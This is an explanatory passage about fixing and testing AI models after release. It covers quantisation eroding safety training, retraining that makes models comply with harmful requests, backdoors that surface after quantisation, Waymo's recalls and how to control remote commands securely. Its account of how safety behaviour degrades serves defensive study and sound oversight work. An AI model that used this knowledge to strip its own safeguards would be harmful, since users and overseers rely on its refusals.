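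Researchers have tried repairing models after quantisation and during it. *Q-resafe* (2025) patches an already quantised model. According to *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, this needs extra training data and gives up some of the efficiency gained from quantisation. *Q-realign* (2026) instead restores safety during quantisation. It was tested on models retrained on data in which up to 20% of the examples were harmful. After the repair, their average harmful score was 7.64%, 5.15 points lower than with the best competing method. The main results are for 8-bit quantisation, which did the least damage in the unlearning tests, so they are weak evidence of how well the repair works on the 2-bit and 4-bit models on phones.

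Retraining can also damage safety behaviour before anyone compresses the model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested models that initially complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. After retraining on 100 harmless examples, they complied with more than 52% in every condition. Choosing examples that conflicted least with the safety training helped only partly, cutting the rate from 83% to 54.2% in one model. A maker that retrains its phone assistant to write better summaries therefore has to test again whether it refuses harmful requests.

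### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo should find behavioural fixes easier to deliver than almost any other maker, because it owns every car in its fleet, knows which software each one has, and doesn't have to wait for an owner to approve an update. Its attempt to stop the cars from passing school buses therefore tests whether a fix works when delivery isn't a problem.

American drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped correctly and then moved off too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which had not caused this problem before. The new release changed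 how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and as a result it sometimes treated a correctly stopped car as an obstruction to the school bus.

Waymo detected the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October Waymo decided to send a correction outside its normal release schedule. It rolled out the correction to the whole fleet in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The formal recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles that already had the correction.

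According to The Robot Report, officials in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases of Waymo cars passing the district's school buses, including five after the company had assured them that updates would solve the problem. In early December Waymo said its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). The National Transportation Safety Board is examining further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026 (NTSB).

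In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The article also notes that opening an inquiry is not a finding against the company.

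Most of the incidents came after the fix, which shows that the problem continued but not that the fix achieved nothing, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and about 51 more weeks passed before the inquiry opened. If the fix had done nothing and the cars had met school buses at a steady rate, about 85% of the incidents would have come afterwards. If only slightly more than half did, the rate would have fallen by about 80%. This calculation ignores school holidays and changes in how far the fleet drove, and NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents.

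### Closed lanes

Waymo has had similar trouble with roadworks. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

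Waymo restricted freeway driving again and sent out new software, which all its driverless vehicles had by 29 June. The update made the vehicles better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed a vehicle that might have entered one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a vehicle that had entered a construction zone.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The order, dated 11 November, covers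 only California, but Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the closed lanes without a final remedy, so for now the cars stay off freeways. The same day, it recalled the same vehicles because they sometimes failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, a fault it had already corrected with a software update.

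It isn't clear whether the autumn incidents had the same cause as those in spring. A closed lane can involve signs, cones, parked lorries or a police car in many arrangements, and a model may handle those its engineers studied but fail on others. The incident rate per mile may have fallen after June, but outsiders can't calculate it without the fleet's freeway mileage.

Turning a feature off has risks too. Rivers notes that Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that advantage also holds on freeways, some passengers are now less safe because they make the same trips with a human driver. That doesn't justify robotaxis driving at speed past road workers, who never chose to share the lane with them.

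### Tesla's warnings and Apple's headlines

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because its driver assistance system, Autopilot, did too little to keep drivers watching the road. The over-the-air fix added more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver's attention. It changed the controls around the driving model, much as a new threshold does.

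NHTSA opened an inquiry into that remedy in April 2024, after crashes involving cars that already had it. The crash reports alone are weak evidence, for the same reason as Waymo's incidents, because two million cars drive so many miles. The regulator was also concerned that part of the remedy worked only if the owner turned it on, and that a driver could easily turn it off. A car could therefore have the new software without that protection, and drivers who didn't want to watch the road had the most reason to decline it.

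Some iPhones used Apple's AI to condense several notifications into one line. In December 2024 the BBC complained that one summary, shown under its name, falsely stated that a murder suspect had shot himself. Instead of trying to correct the feature immediately, Apple turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps in iOS 18.3, released in late January 2025, about six weeks after the complaint. The change reached each phone only when the phone installed that update.

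News summaries returned in iOS 26 later that year, with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning. The warning is sensible, but it leaves readers to spot the mistakes, and a summary is of little use to readers who have to open the article to check it.

### What to test before release

The maker has to test a fix on the quantised file it will ship, as it does for backdoors that appear only after quantisation. It can also compare the old and new quantised files, which takes seconds. If only 1% or 2% of the stored values differ after a major correction, rounding may have removed much of the fix, although a small number of changed weights can sometimes be enough for it to work.

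The maker then has to repeat the tests for each version of the model on each type of chip, since chips differ slightly in their arithmetic. Three versions and five types of chip make up to 15 combinations. Testing only the newest phone would miss most of them, including those on the older phones that many people use.

An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it worse at some things. Suppose the old model gets 950 of 1,000 test pictures right and the new one 960. The new model may have corrected 40 mistakes and made 30 new ones. If all 30 show wheelchair users, the update has introduced a serious fault despite the higher average. The maker should therefore compare the two models picture by picture and have someone look at every picture that only the old model got right.

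The test also needs variants of the original failure that the maker left out of training. For the school buses, these might include a bus at dusk, one on the far side of the road, one partly hidden by a van, and one whose lights flash before the stop arm extends. Without them, a model can pass by learning only the scenes in its training data.

If a model passes 300 varied tests without a failure, the maker can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of situations like those tested. For a car that meets thousands of school buses a week, a 1% failure rate would be far too high. Simulation makes it easy to run many more tests, but only of situations that someone has thought to simulate.

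To find unexpected changes in behaviour, a maker can run the new model alongside the old one in real use, without letting the new one control anything, and record where the two disagree. Engineers then look only at the disagreements. A self-driving car may have enough spare computing power for this, but most phones don't have the memory to run two language models at once.

### Faults too rare for a rollout to catch

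A staged rollout works best for catching crashes and other faults that leave an error report. When a car drives past a stopped school bus, its software has carried out the action it calculated and reports no error, so someone has to notice that the behaviour was wrong.

The fault may also be too rare to appear in an early stage. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo's 12 citations occurred over about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. A first stage with 1% of the cars would drive about 20,000 miles in a week, so the chance of even one such citation would be less than 2%. The August release was in limited use for weeks before most of the fleet received it, and the first known incident came after that.

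Some incidents, including the first one Waymo found, lead to no citation, so the true rate was higher. NHTSA also thought earlier incidents had probably gone unreported. Better monitoring would catch more incidents, and a stage could look for near misses, such as a car that stops for a bus and then begins to creep forward.

Citations are so rare that it is also hard to confirm that a fix worked. If the fix had no effect, the whole fleet would still have about a 19% chance of going a week without a citation. To be 95% sure that the rate had fallen at all, Waymo would need about 3.6 million miles without a citation, or nearly two weeks of driving by the whole fleet. To be equally sure that the rate had fallen by 90%, it would need 36 million citation-free miles, about 18 weeks at the 2025 mileage. A company that announces success two weeks after an update is therefore relying on its laboratory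 tests.

Few other makers could do even this calculation. They may not know how many relevant situations their devices encounter, and a camera that misses one intruder in 10,000 does not report the miss.

### What a maker is allowed to see

Waymo can study its mistakes because its cars record their surroundings, but the maker of a phone's image filter has no such record because the pictures stay on the phone. To learn whether an updated filter works, the maker would want the pictures it got wrong, which are often the ones people least want to share.

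Asking users to report mistakes helps, but the reports will mainly be about needless warnings. Someone who taps past a warning and finds a picture of a sand dune may well report it, but someone who receives an explicit picture that the filter missed may be too embarrassed, or may be a child who doesn't know that reporting is possible. A maker that relied on such reports could end up repeatedly weakening the filter.

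Phones can send counts instead of pictures, with added randomness so that no single report reveals anything certain. Suppose the maker asks each phone whether its owner dismissed a warning today. The phone makes a secret random choice and gives the true answer half the time. The rest of the time it answers yes or no at random. If the true share of yes answers is $p$, the maker receives a share

$$q = \frac{p}{2} + \frac{1}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 2q - \frac{1}{2}.$$

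If 2% of owners dismissed a warning, the maker would expect 26% of the answers to be yes. With a million phones, the random answers typically shift the estimate by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the maker could easily detect a rise in dismissals from 2% to 3%.

The same method fails for rare faults. To detect a fault that affects 1 phone in 10,000 clearly above the noise, the maker would need answers from about 675 million phones. Adding less randomness to the answers would reduce that number but reveal more about each owner. The maker also can't tell from the count whether the filter was right, because an owner may dismiss a correct warning. And the phone can't count the explicit pictures that its filter missed, because it has no better filter to compare against.

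Makers can learn about some of the filter's mistakes from paid testers and from volunteers who agree to report them. Volunteers may not resemble everyone else, and a filter that works on their pictures may work less well for people of other ages or skin colours. Independent researchers can test the filter on pictures collected with consent, without access to anyone's phone. That is a strong reason to let them run the installed version, even though doing so also helps people looking for ways around the filter.

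Makers of cars and roadside cameras can often get plenty of recordings, but most of the people in them are passers-by who never agreed to be recorded. A company can limit the intrusion by keeping only the seconds around a possible mistake, blurring faces before engineers watch, and deleting the recording once the mistake is fixed. Stored footage can reach people who should not have it, as the opened Flock camera showed.

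### Who else can use the switch

A maker that can change a model's behaviour overnight can also change it in ways the owner doesn't want. For example, an app that a phone owner relies on to describe pictures may suddenly get worse at it. Some built-in models update in the background, so the owner may not know that anything has changed.

Governments may want to use the same power. In 2021 Apple announced a plan for iPhones to check photographs against a list of known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its cloud service. Critics objected that a government could order the company to add other images to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. A filter whose weights can change raises the same concern, and a newly banned subject would be harder to detect because a file of weights contains no readable list of what is banned.

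Official control can also be legitimate. California's rules let local emergency officials temporarily close an area to driverless cars, and any car already inside must leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Such an order can keep robotaxis out of firefighters' way. But someone could try to forge one to clear cars from a street or trap them elsewhere, so a maker must be able to confirm that the order came from the officials.

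Attackers may find it easier to take over the control system than to alter a model. The people who attacked the French supermarkets only had to change settings on the refrigeration controllers. A criminal who could raise the alarm threshold on a million security cameras would disable them, even though their software would still pass every signature check.

These risks are a reason to restrict remote control, but for machines that can hurt people, removing it altogether would be worse. Waymo had no final fix for flooded roads in April 2026, and without remote limits its cars would have kept driving on them until it had one. In the supermarkets, too, the problem was that the controllers accepted commands from strangers.

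Devices can refuse commands outside safe limits. A freezer that never accepted a network setting above −15°C would have ignored the order for 150°C. A car could accept a lower speed limit immediately but require a fully tested and signed release to raise one. Which changes are safe depends on the product. Switching off a phone's news summaries harms almost nobody, but switching off a burglar alarm could help a burglar, so the alarm should require its owner's approval. Driverless cars need a safe way to pull over, and the maker shouldn't be able to stop thousands of them in traffic with one unchecked command.

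Commands need the same signatures, version numbers and expiry dates as software updates, or an attacker could switch a feature off by replaying a genuine command from last month. An emergency command can't wait six days for a staged rollout, but it can run on a few hundred devices for ten minutes before it goes to the rest.

Owners need to know when a maker has remotely changed how their device behaves. A phone could list every change to its models and filters, with the date and the reason, and let the owner postpone those that don't affect safety. A public log of commands, like the logs proposed for software releases, would let outsiders notice an order sent to only one country or a few hundred people. Such a log would work well for a phone maker that changes its filter once a month. Waymo changes its cars' limits with the weather, so its log would need a separate list of orders that affect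 the whole fleet to be readable.
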